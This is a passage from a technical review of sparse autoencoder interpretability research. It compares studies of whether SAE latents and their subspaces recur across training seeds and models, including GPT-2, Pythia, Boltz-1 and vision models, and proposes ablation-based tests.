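| Yes | Well below the reference | The grouping or the measure is at fault | Near-duplicates, and matches left out of a group |
| No | Close to the reference, with low chance | Same subspace, described with other directions | Whether the subspace is too crowded for low cosines |
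| No | Between chance and the reference | Partial overlap, or one subspace inside the other | Both one-way scores and the list of angles |
| No | Close to chance, with low chance | Different subspaces, or incomplete groups | Another grouping rule, or a larger group in the second run |
| No | Any score, with chance close to the reference | Undecided | Smaller groups |

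## What synthetic, language-model and protein-model runs show

Few studies have measured subspace overlap between SAE runs, and their conclusions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude from GPT-2 that latents that rarely reappear still share a subspace across runs. Jedryszek and Crook looked for a shared subspace behind five latents of a protein model and found none. Both results are easier to judge after seeing a synthetic case in which the experimenters knew the true directions.

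### Twenty directions in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point anywhere in the space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight of these directions, each with weight one. They trained TopK SAEs on these data with $k = 8$, changing only the seed.

The 80 generic directions reappeared in nearly every run, and their latents matched the true directions almost exactly. The 20 planar directions reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, and their latents matched the true directions poorly. The same difference appeared for several other values of $k$ and of the subspace's dimension. The latents learned for the planar directions still overlapped between runs more than a random baseline would. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs recover the shared subspace but choose different directions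 inside it.

The experiment shows that putting some of the true directions in a small subspace is enough to make their latents unstable. It is less clear that the runs differ only in their choice of directions in the plane, because latents in a plane are likely to match by chance. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 about 25 per cent of the time. If each run had 20 latents scattered around the plane, a latent would have a match that close in another run more than 99 per cent of the time.

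Fewer latents would not explain the result either. Reconstructing every point in a plane with non-negative activations takes at least three latents, with neighbours less than 180 degrees apart. However they are arranged, at least half the directions in the plane are close enough to one of them to count as a match. A latent lying in the plane at a random angle would therefore have a match at least half the time, which is twice the observed rate.

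Many of the learned latents therefore probably point partly or wholly outside the plane, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't draw this inference from the geometry. To estimate how far outside they point, suppose every latent has a share $s$ of its squared length in the plane, and the rest points in directions unrelated to those of other runs. Two latents that agree perfectly within the plane then have an average cosine of $s$, so most of them fail to match only if $s$ is below about 0.7. The average reappearance of 0.25 also fits a mixture in which a few latents lie in the plane and always match while the others point elsewhere.

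The other measurements fit this inference. If the latents were confined to the plane, their effective rank would be at most 2 and the overlap between runs would be 1. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the effective rank as smaller than that of the generic latents, and the overlap as "clearly above the random baseline", which is weaker than full overlap. The poor match with the true directions also fits, because with 20 true directions around the circle, nearly any latent in the plane would be close to one of them.

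A subspace with more dimensions would test the idea more cleanly. With 20 latents scattered in eight dimensions, for example, a latent would have a match only about 30 per cent of the time, even if they all stayed in the subspace. If few latents reappeared but the overlap was close to 1, that would then be good evidence that the runs had learned different directions for the same subspace.

### Recovering the true directions from the errors

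The data contain the 20 planar directions that the SAEs failed to find. If each data point uses eight different directions, about a third of the points include exactly one from the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues used such points to recover the planar directions.

They selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active and added that latent's decoder vector to each point's reconstruction error. If the SAE has represented the generic directions correctly, those directions cancel and only the true planar direction remains. For example, suppose the true direction is (0.87, 0.50) within the plane and the SAE represents it with a latent along (1, 0) at an activation of one. The error is (−0.13, 0.50), and adding (1, 0) recovers (0.87, 0.50).

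Gerasimov and colleagues grouped the resulting vectors with $k$-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and replaced the unstable decoder vectors with the cluster centres. The new vectors matched the true directions much better, though not perfectly. The method requires the number of planar directions, which nobody knows for a language model. Retraining the encoder with the new vectors fixed did not improve the reconstruction.

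The data determine the 20 directions in the plane, and a dictionary that contains all 100 true directions reconstructs every point perfectly with eight latents. But the loss barely favours the true directions over others in the same plane. Suppose 20 latents were spaced evenly around the plane. When a data point contains only one planar direction, the nearest latent would leave less than 1 per cent of that direction's squared length unexplained, or about 0.1 per cent of the whole data point's squared length if all the directions have similar lengths. Evenly spaced latents would match across runs, however, so the trained SAEs must have stopped at some other solution.

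### The unstable latents of GPT-2

In the synthetic data, the unstable latents came from a subspace that filled 2 of 32 dimensions. Those in GPT-2 are much less concentrated. Their effective rank, given earlier as a range, is 59 per cent of the dimensions for latents with no match in any other run and 65 per cent for all latents that reappeared in at most 5 per cent of runs. The latents with no match are the most concentrated, but even they use about 450 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues call these subspaces "lower-rank" in comparison with the stable latents, whose effective rank is about 80 per cent of the dimensions.

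The comparison between runs averaged the captured energy of the unstable latents over all pairs of runs for every $r$. The resulting curve lay close to the one for directions taken from the same run. The same was true of the stable latents, which is less surprising because a stable latent has a near-copy in almost every run.

Much of this capture comes from chance when $r$ is large, so the curve is most informative at small $r$. Gerasimov and colleagues plot a random baseline for the synthetic data but report none for GPT-2, nor any baseline drawn from the model's activations.

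Even so, the two curves are too close for the unstable latents to be random directions spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. If each run's group consisted of 1,300 such directions, then by standard random matrix theory the top 384 directions of a group would capture about 81 per cent of that group's own energy, because they fit its accidental irregularities, but only 50 per cent of another group's. A gap of 31 points would be hard to describe as a close approximation, so the unstable latents of different runs must lean towards many of the same directions.

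They could do that without sharing any small subspace. GPT-2 may represent spelling mainly in one part of its activation space, in which case each run would place its many word-fragment latents there. We can't tell how much overlap remains unexplained without a baseline drawn from the same uneven distribution.

The second test gives some evidence that the region is specific to unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict from a decoder vector alone whether its latent was unstable. It worked almost as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on. Its F1 score was about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared and about 0.67 with a looser limit of 10 per cent of runs. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged latents that are unstable) with recall (the share of unstable latents that are flagged).

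Only about 10 per cent of the latents are unstable, so flagging every latent would give a precision of about 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.18. The classifier does far better. An F1 of 0.7 could mean, for example, that it finds 70 per cent of the unstable latents and that 70 per cent of the latents it flags are unstable.

This test gives limited evidence about subspaces. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of a decoder vector's coordinates, so it detects whether unstable latents tend to point to one side of the space. If they pointed equally often in opposite directions within a subspace, the classifier would fail however small the subspace was. Its success shows that they tend to point to one side, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared subspace.

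Transfer between runs is also easier than it looks for latents that aren't unstable, because most of them have near-copies in the run used to train the classifier. Unstable latents have almost no such copies, so the classifier has to generalise to find them in a new run.

Gerasimov and colleagues note that which latents count as stable or unstable depends on two thresholds, although the main trends hold under reasonable changes to either. They present the subspace analysis as evidence for one mechanism and say it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

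### A direction that every run builds differently

One source of instability in language models is the single direction that dominates the variance in many of them, which comes from a few very large activations. Delisle and Tan found that between 38 and 106 latents per model together rebuild this direction, though each points only partly along it. At most 2.6 per cent of these latents had a match in another run. A run can rebuild the direction from many different sets of such latents, as their construction with two latents showed.

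Delisle and Tan also measured subspace overlap between runs using a larger group, all latents whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is more than five times the median. The table extends the two earlier cases to all nine models, with the same correction for chance.

| Model | Dimensions of the group | Mean squared cosine | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
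| Pythia-70M | 318 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 486 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 585 | 0.548 | 0.272 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 352 | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.39 |

The overlap exceeds chance in every model but is far from complete. In GPT-2, we can learn little from the group about the latents that rebuild the dominant direction, because it is too broad. It contains 455 of 2,962 live latents, or about 15 per cent, and the same rule would select about 13 per cent of random directions. The groups in Pythia-6.9B and Qwen are much more selective and have low chance levels. In these two models, a quarter to a third of the subspace recurs in another run after allowing for chance.

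Outside the dominant direction, the subspace differs between runs partly because the latents' contributions cancel. In Qwen, the squared lengths of these separate contributions add up to 457 times the squared length of their sum, compared with a ratio close to 1 for random sets of latents of the same size. Each run has large components in its own directions, but they mostly cancel in the reconstruction, so comparing the spans of decoder vectors understates the agreement between runs.

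Delisle and Tan also tested whether a different objective would make runs learn more of the same latents. They added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and kept the other settings, including data order, the same. With the strongest penalty, the share of all latents with a match in another run rose from 46 to 57 per cent. The number of active latents and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction both changed by less than 1 per cent.

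This experiment isolates the effect of the penalty better than comparisons between separate types of SAE. Since the runs agree more without reconstructing worse, some of the original disagreement must have come from runs reaching different solutions that score about equally under the TopK objective. But 43 per cent of the latents still had no match. The dominant direction can't explain most of them, because only about 1 per cent of live latents help reconstruct it. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, 44 to 68 per cent of latents matched across the models, about the same as before.

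The result fits a prediction in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper on when separately trained networks learn the same representation. The paper treats the choice of directions within a shared subspace as an approximate gauge freedom, meaning that changing the directions leaves what they describe almost unchanged. By analogy with linear autoencoders, it predicts that the starting weights and the penalty should strongly affect agreement on single directions but have less effect on agreement on the subspace. Delisle and Tan's experiment supports the prediction about directions. Testing the prediction about the subspace would require measuring the same groups' subspace overlap with and without the penalty.

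### Crowded latents reappear more often

If unstable latents came from small subspaces packed with latents, as in the synthetic data, they should have many close neighbours in their own dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) expected this too in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and measured each latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same run.

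They found instead that latents in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones. Of the six statistics they tried, crowding best predicted stability on its own. In a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is in the more crowded region about 82 per cent of the time.

Since crowding can create accidental matches, Lim and colleagues also compared when the latents fire. A stable latent's activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its best match in another run, and a correlation of at most 0.03 with those of its second-best match. The agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions. The matches therefore seem to be the same latent learned twice, rather than arbitrary members of a shared subspace.

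Lim and colleagues take this as evidence against the shared-subspace account. It is evidence against applying that account to matched latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues proposed it for unmatched ones. The finding also rules out small subspaces crowded with latents as the usual source of instability in these SAEs, because unstable latents in such subspaces would have had more close neighbours. The unmatched latents could still lie in a shared region of several hundred dimensions, since latents scattered over that many dimensions need not be close to each other.

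The evidence comes mainly from one layer of a small model, although crowding was also the best predictor in GPT-2. Lim and colleagues left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so the comparison is missing some of the rarest latents, which could behave differently.

### Metal-binding sites in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook tested whether SAE runs share a subspace for particular concepts. They used three runs on a 384-dimensional layer of the protein-structure model Boltz-1. Each SAE had 2,048 latents, of which up to 256 could be active for each residue (one amino acid in the chain).

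One run had latents with a specific biological meaning. Four of them respond to residues that hold a zinc ion in place. These residues are usually histidines or cysteines, and the ones on which the latents fired were 6 to 13 times as likely to be annotated zinc-binding sites as the average histidine or cysteine. A fifth latent responds to a histidine in a short sequence that many kinases, a family of enzymes, have near their catalytic site. It detected 9 of the 23 such sequences in the data.

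All five latents were unstable. Their average cosine with their matches in the other two runs was between 0.21 and 0.41. The latents clearly track something real, so Jedryszek and Crook asked whether the other runs represent the same thing with different directions. For each latent, they used the mean squared cosine to compare its groups of up to eight co-firing latents between runs.

| Latents compared | How the partners were chosen | Mean overlap |
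|---|---|---|
| Artificial rotation within one subspace | Known in advance | 1.00 |
| Amino-acid detectors | Decoder vectors | 0.85 |
| Amino-acid detectors | Firing | 0.36 |
| Latents that failed an interpretability test | Firing | 0.23 (median 0.15) |
| Zinc and catalytic latents | Firing | 0.13 |
| Random eight-dimensional subspaces | None | 0.02 |

The zinc and catalytic latents score well above chance but no higher than latents without a recognisable meaning. The mean for the latter is 0.23 only because one scored 0.91, so the median of 0.15 is the better comparison. For comparison with 0.13, two groups of eight that shared exactly one direction and were otherwise unrelated would score about 0.14. A score this low is hard to explain if both groups are complete sets of latents for the same subspace.

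The amino-acid detectors give reason to doubt that the groups were complete. Each of these latents fires on a particular amino acid, and many recur individually across runs. In the same SAEs, the overlap was 0.85 when Jedryszek and Crook chose the latents' partners by comparing decoder vectors, but 0.36 when they chose them by comparing firing. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because choosing partners by their decoder vectors favours those that overlap. But matching by firing gave 0.36 even for concepts on which the runs largely agree, so it could easily give a low score to a concept that the runs represent with different directions.

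A likely cause is that firing together is a loose criterion for grouping latents. An amino-acid detector's group contains the detector and up to seven other latents, which may fire on the same residues for unrelated reasons. If these other latents differ between runs, they lower the overlap even when the detector recurs exactly. A score of 0.36 is about what we would see if three of the eight directions matched.

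Jedryszek and Crook therefore compare the five latents with 0.36 rather than 0.85, because both groups then go through the same procedure. The five still fall far short of it. However, the comparison is fair only if the grouping works equally well for both, and there is reason to think it doesn't. An amino-acid detector can fire on most residues of its kind, whereas the zinc latents fired on at most 8 per cent of the amino acids they respond to. The latent for the catalytic histidine fired on only 17 of about 196,000 residues, so a few residues can determine its partners. But Jedryszek and Crook found that overlap didn't depend on how often a latent fires across their sample.

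All four zinc latents come from the same run, in a sample of about 150 latents, so this run appears to divide zinc binding among several latents. If each covers different sites, as in a shattered manifold, grouping latents by firing will miss most of them. Another run could divide the sites differently and still span the same subspace. One could test this by using the annotations to find all the zinc latents in each run and comparing their combined spans, but Jedryszek and Crook interpreted latents in only one of the three runs.

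The main limits, as they note, are that five latents are too few for a general conclusion and that they didn't vary the group size or the minimum correlation. Their result therefore rules out a shared subspace only under this way of grouping.

### How both findings can hold

Gerasimov and colleagues pool all the unstable latents of a run, while Jedryszek and Crook examine one concept at a time. The two tests can give opposite results on the same pair of runs.

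If the unstable latents of every run were scattered at random over the same 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, comparing all 1,300 at once would show that the runs share this region almost perfectly. A test of single concepts, which compares eight latents from one run with eight from another, would not detect the shared region. Two random eight-dimensional subspaces within it have an expected overlap of 8/450, or about 0.02, which is hardly more than the 0.01 expected in the full space.

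If the runs instead used different directions for each of many small subspaces, both tests would give high scores. High overlap between the pooled groups is therefore compatible with either case. It shows that the unstable latents come from the same part of the activation space, but not that another run has an equivalent set of latents for any particular concept. Only a comparison of smaller groups can show that, provided the groups are complete.

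The two studies also differ in how many latents are active relative to the model's dimensions, which could matter as much as the grouping. The Boltz-1 SAEs use up to 256 latents at once in 384 dimensions, compared with 64 in 768 for GPT-2. Lim and colleagues found almost no agreement in a setting similar to Boltz-1's. With 256 active latents in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, only 3.4 per cent of all latents were stable, or about 16 per cent of those that still fired. With 64 active, 64 per cent of all latents were stable. The low overlap in Boltz-1 may therefore reflect little agreement of any kind between its SAEs, and it needn't carry over to sparser ones.

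The concepts also differ. Jedryszek and Crook chose latents with a confirmed biological meaning, whereas the unstable latents in GPT-2 include every latent that did not reappear. Some of the GPT-2 latents may be different descriptions of a shared concept, and others may represent something that only one run learned.

The 96 GPT-2 runs would be well suited to separating these possibilities. A researcher could split the unstable latents into small groups by several different rules, with stable latents as the reference for each. If the small groups overlapped about as much as the stable ones, the runs would be using different directions for the same concepts. If the overlap of the small groups were near 0.02 while the pooled overlap stayed high, the runs would share only a broad region.

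## Testing whether the difference changes what the latents do

Even complete overlap between two small groups describes only their decoder vectors. Whether the groups do the same thing also depends on their encoders.

Suppose run A's group has latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and run B's has latents along (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Both groups span the same plane, so their subspace overlap is 1. But latent activations are never negative, so run A's group can reconstruct only points north-east of the origin, and run B's only points south-west of it. The two groups might never fire on the same token, and removing one would affect different text from removing the other.

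Two individual latents can also have the same decoder vector but fire on different tokens. This is why Nelson and colleagues' definition of near-identifiability has one tolerance for the dictionaries and another for the codes. Their second theorem shows that even identical dictionaries can come with different codes. A single measure across all the codes gives most weight to latents that fire often and strongly, so it can show good agreement even when the codes of rarely firing latents differ.

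Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines direction and firing in one measure for a matched pair. Li sums the squared distance between the two latents' contributions (activation times decoder vector) over all tokens, then divides by the summed squared length of the first latent's contributions. With unit-length decoder vectors, this layer error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

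where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations, and $r$ is the length of the second list divided by that of the first.

Whatever the value of $r$, the error is at least $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore have a layer error of at least 0.51, even if they fire on exactly the same tokens. For the error to be as low as 0.25, the limit Li uses, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. Many pairs that count as matched at the usual threshold therefore make noticeably different contributions.

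### How much unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues masked latents in their SAEs by setting the activations to zero, then measured the loss in reconstruction quality and next-token accuracy. Masking $4N$ unstable latents did less damage on both measures than masking $N$ stable ones, so an unstable latent accounts on average for less than a quarter of the damage that a stable one does. The main GPT-2 setting has about 1,600 unstable latents and 8,500 stable ones. If the result holds for the whole unstable group, masking that group would do less damage than masking about 400 stable latents, or 5 per cent of them.

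This limits how much the disagreement between runs can affect average reconstruction, but unstable latents may still matter on some tokens where they fire. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 hardly changes an average, even if it is essential on that token. Song and colleagues found that rare latents agree less between runs, so part of the difference may come from frequency. Comparing stable and unstable latents that fire equally often and equally strongly would show how much.

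Masking a whole group also measures only its net contribution. The latents that Delisle and Tan studied have large contributions that mostly cancel. Removing half of them would leave the other half uncancelled, so it would change the reconstruction much more than removing all of them. Masking a group can therefore have little effect even when its individual latents have large effects.

Because the test masks latents within one run, it also can't show whether the unstable latents describe a shared subspace or directions that only one run learned.

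### Carrying an ablation from one run to another

Li compared effects between runs directly, using the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. To ablate a latent, Li subtracted its contribution from every token at one layer and ran the remaining layers. Li then did the same with the latent's one-to-one match from another run, and compared the two changes in the model's output, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$:

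$$\text{output error} = \frac{\sum\|\delta_B - \delta_A\|^2}{\sum\|\delta_A\|^2}.$$

The sums run over the same held-out images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect.

In each of three settings, Li trained five L1 SAEs with different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired each latent with its match in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

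| Setting | Latents | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7 | Share of these that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 20% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 52% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 79% | 89% |

No pair passed unless both cosines were above 0.7, but many pairs above that threshold still failed. Dictionary size also seems to matter. Li had developed the test on a dictionary of 6,144 latents at layer 11 of DINOv2, where 41 per cent of pairs passed, compared with 70 per cent for the dictionary half that size. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding on dictionary size.

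The percentages depend on the limit of 0.25. With a limit of 0.5, 16 per cent of pairs pass at DINOv2 layer 6 and 75 per cent pass in the smaller dictionary at layer 11. The controls suggest that pairs very rarely pass by chance. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li paired each latent with another latent's match, and none passed when the second SAE kept random decoder vectors throughout training.

Matching decoder vectors do not guarantee that two latents behave alike. In another check, Li copied each SAE and shuffled the encoder vectors among the latents, leaving every decoder vector in place. Each latent then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs in any setting passed.

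The layer error predicted the outcome of this test well. A limit of 0.25 at the edited layer gave the wrong prediction for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. On a fresh set of images, a rule based only on how similarly the latents fired was wrong for 41 to 57 pairs, and one based only on the decoder and encoder cosines was wrong for 56 to 81. But later layers can amplify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and it failed again on images that Li had not used to find it.

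The latents that passed in all four other runs usually reconstructed more variance than random sets of the same size. They reconstructed more than all 200 random sets in every SAE at DINOv2 layer 6 and in four of the five for SigLIP, but in only one of five for the smaller DINOv2 dictionary. This mostly fits the masking result, since recurring latents tend to contribute more.

### Replacing one latent with several

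Li also tried to imitate each latent with several latents from the other run. One method added latents one at a time, up to eight. The other used ridge regression to fit a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in the second SAE. In each setting, between 544 and 2,048 pairs had failed the two-cosine condition, and regression produced at most 11 passes among them.

Two runs can fail this test even if they share a subspace. Suppose each run covers a plane with four latents. Run A's latents point north, south, east and west, and run B's are rotated by 45 degrees. Both runs reconstruct every point exactly. Run A's eastward latent contributes nothing at a point due north, but run B's north-eastern latent fires both there and at points due east. A weighted sum of run B's latents with fixed weights can't include the north-eastern latent's contribution in one place and leave it out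 in the other.

If the points are spread evenly around a circle, the best single match for run A's eastward latent has a layer error of 0.93. The best weighted sum of run B's latents has an error of 0.43, which still fails. Removing all four latents in each run gives an error of 0, because both groups contribute the same vector at every point.

Li's result shows that other runs rarely contain a fixed combination of latents that does the same job as an unmatched latent. It does not show whether whole groups of latents do the same job across runs.

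### Similar scores from different latents

Two SAEs can also score alike on standard tests even when few of their latents match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, using three language models. One measure was loss recovered, which shows how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. For BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was between 0.979 and 0.985 with 5 million tokens and between 0.987 and 0.992 with 500 million.

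The latents matched much less well. Ghosh and colleagues counted shared latents by Paulo and Belrose's rule and reported how often the encoder and decoder matchings agree. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, compared with the SAEs trained on 500 million tokens.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: matchings agree | BatchTopK: shared | L1: matchings agree | L1: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
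| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Some of their tests also removed latents. One ablated 20 latents related to a concept and scored how well this removed a misleading correlation from a classifier. In one BatchTopK setting with 16,384 latents, the score was 0.352 with 5 million tokens and 0.354 with 500 million. Groups of latents can be about equally useful for an edit even if few of them recur individually. But similar scores don't show that the edits have the same effect on the same inputs, and other scores, such as those for removing unwanted knowledge, varied irregularly with the amount of data.

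This study varies the amount of data, not the seed. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched latents, and in two pairs both latents have the same number, such as 2,782 in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely if the runs were independent, so the SAEs may have shared their starting weights. If they did, the low agreement is more surprising. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more varied data and how much from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of training steps as fixed, but they also used each activation only once, and 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 of their batches.

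Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a similar contrast for small networks that solve physics equations. They trained three networks on each of six equations and three SAEs on each network, with 512 latents for 128 dimensions. Matched latents from different SAEs had an average cosine of 0.35, and 1.5 per cent exceeded 0.7. A random direction's best match among 512 others would have a cosine of about 0.27, so the dictionaries agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

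Patil and colleagues then removed latents and measured the smallest share of the space-time grid that contained 80 per cent of the effect. This share averaged 0.32 for SAE latents and 0.59 for principal components, so the effect was more concentrated for SAE latents. They conclude that localisation is a stable property of the network even though the individual latents are not.

The evidence for this stability is weak. They measured localisation on one SAE per network, so they compared retrained networks, not SAE seeds. They report a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads in their results table range from 0.11 to 0.33 (these may include differences between concepts). For their control, they define a negative value to mean that the chosen latent is more localised than comparable ones, yet they interpret positive values for four equations as favourable.

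The measure also has a simpler explanation. In these networks the output is a linear function of the layer they edited, so removing latent $k$ changes the output by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\, W_{out} d_k,$$

where $W_{out}$ is the network's final weight matrix. The decoder vector sets only the size and sign of the effect, and its shape is the latent's firing pattern. Any sparsity penalty favours latents that fire on a small part of the grid, so different SAEs could all produce localised effects while representing different things.

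### When the base model was retrained

Within each setting, Li compared SAEs that took the same activations as input. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared SAEs from nine versions of Pythia-70M, each version trained from a different seed. At intermediate layers, the decoder vectors had high cosine similarity across models. At least 99 per cent had a match above 0.5, and the mean maximum was 0.91 to 0.93. But when McCann applied one model's SAE to another model's activations, the explained variance was negative from the third layer on, which is worse than always predicting the mean activation.

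McCann explains this by a rotation of the whole activation space. Two models could compute the same function in different coordinates, so that an encoder from one model reads the other's activations from the wrong angle. To test this, McCann ran the same text through both models and fitted the orthogonal matrix that best maps one set of activations onto the other:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O = I}\|A_2 O - A_1\|_F.$$

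Each row of $A_1$ and $A_2$ holds the two models' activations for the same token. After this rotation, the first model's SAE explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The fitted matrices were statistically indistinguishable from random rotations.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the matching decoder vectors. If the two models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, the decoder vectors for the same features should differ by that rotation too. Their best cosines should then be close to chance, which is about 0.16 for 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, rather than above 0.9. The vectors could still match if the SAEs started from the same weights and their decoder vectors moved little, but McCann does not report whether this happened.

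The recovered reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a rotation that only aligned the directions of high variance could restore much of the score. In a small transformer that McCann trained on bracket matching, an SAE reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations about as well as it reconstructed rotated activations. A stricter test is whether each latent fires in the same pattern on the two models. On Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's activations on the two models rose from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, so the rotation explains some of the difference but far from all of it.

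A rotation of the whole space can't explain why two SAEs trained on the same model disagree, because both receive the same activations in the same coordinates and no rotation is needed to align their inputs. Their latents can still point in different directions within a subspace. One can test for this, because turning one run's latents within their span while the activations stay fixed changes which tokens those latents fire on. If two models instead differ by a rotation of the whole space, the activations and latents turn together, so corresponding latents still fire on the same tokens.

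An orthogonal alignment can distinguish a rotation of the whole space from a different choice of directions within small subspaces. One would fit $R$ on some text, use it to map the second model's activations and decoder vectors into the first model's coordinates, and then compare the SAEs on other text. If single latents then match in both direction and firing, the rotation was the main difference. If only the spans of small groups of latents match, the runs also learned different directions within those spans. Comparing two SAEs trained on the first model with different seeds would show how much agreement to expect when there is no rotation.

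One can also fit a rotation within a single span, but a good fit means little for small groups of latents. In four dimensions, some rotation or reflection maps any four perpendicular latents exactly onto any other perpendicular four. A close fit with 20 latents in four dimensions would be informative, because specifying their directions takes 60 numbers and a rotation has only six free parameters.

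McCann also expects steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, to work in another model after the same rotation. Without the rotation, their effects in the other Pythia models were 1.8 to 10 times as large as in the original. McCann's blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists the improvement from rotation as a prediction, not a result.

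### Removing the whole group

To find out whether two runs use different latents for the same job, a researcher can edit the whole matched group in each run and compare the effects. There are two ways to remove a group $G$ from an activation vector $x$:

$$x - \sum_{i \in G} z_i d_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad x - QQ^{\top}(x - \bar{x}),$$

where $Q$ holds an orthonormal basis of the group's span and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The first edit removes what the latents contribute on each token, and so depends on their encoders. The second removes everything that varies within their span, whether or not the latents fire.

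If the two spans coincide, the second edit is the same for both runs, so equal effects add nothing to the overlap score. The second edit is useful when the overlap is partial, because it shows whether the dimensions that only one run's group spans matter to the model. The first edit tests more, since for the effects to be equal the two groups must also fire on the same inputs with the same combined strength. One can use Li's output error to compare the effects of either edit across runs.

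| Remove one matched latent | Remove the group's contribution | Remove the span | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect | Same effect | Same effect | The runs learned the same latents |
| Different | Same effect | Same effect | Same subspace and same job, divided differently among latents |
| Different | Different | Same effect | Same subspace, but the groups fire on different inputs |
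| Different | Different | Different | Different subspaces, or incomplete groups |

Editing single latents is one control, because it shows whether there is a difference that comparing groups could explain. The other controls are the same as in the overlap measurements: random spans that remove about as much variance as the matched group, and groups of stable latents matched one by one.

Steering gives a complementary test. One could take a direction in run A's span, such as the difference between the average activations for Monday and Tuesday, and project it onto run B's span. If the part lost in the projection doesn't matter, adding the original direction should have a similar effect to adding its projection to the same activations. Steering requires choosing a strength, and Li used ablation to avoid that choice.

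The groups have to be small, because removing the span of all of GPT-2's unstable latents at once would probably disrupt the model regardless of what those latents represent.

None of the studies discussed here has run this test on matched groups. Li's replacements come closest, but they combine latents from one run to imitate a single latent from another.

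## What each result allows one to claim, and what to do about it

Until someone runs that test on matched groups, the published comparisons support less than people often conclude. When two runs disagree, one might claim that a run missed features, that nothing determines the directions inside a subspace, or that the model has no unique set of features. These claims need different evidence, and any one can be true while the others are false.

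### Three claims

In the table, "reference" again means the overlap score of matched stable latents.

| Claim | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A run missed features | Low basis agreement, overlap near chance for complete groups, and an effect that no group in the other run reproduces | Overlap near the reference, or a group in the other run with the same effect |
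| The directions inside a subspace are undetermined | Low basis agreement, overlap near the reference, and different effects for single latents but the same effect for whole groups | High basis agreement between independent runs, or low overlap for complete groups |
| The model has no unique set of features | Undetermined directions under many training objectives, and a model that responds alike to rival directions | One set of directions that recurs under different objectives and has cleaner effects than its rotations |

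In a weak sense, every run misses features. The TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on GPT-2 leave about 11 per cent of the variance unexplained. A stronger claim is that run B misses a particular latent in run A, and one can test this without choosing a group. If run B lacks that latent's direction, its reconstruction error should have a large component along the latent's decoder vector on the tokens where the latent fires. For example, if the latent contributes 5 units on a token and the component of run B's error in that direction is nearly 5, run B has missed it. If the component is near zero, run B reconstructs that part of the activation with other latents, although these may have nothing to do with the concept.

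Researchers who claim that directions are undetermined should specify why. The loss may be the same for several sets of directions, or it may be lower for one set that training doesn't reach. In the synthetic experiment with 20 directions in a plane, the data determined the directions, but the runs didn't find them. A researcher can check whether the loss differs between two runs' directions by replacing run B's group of latents with run A's, retraining the encoder and comparing the losses. If the losses are equal, the two groups are equally good under the objective.

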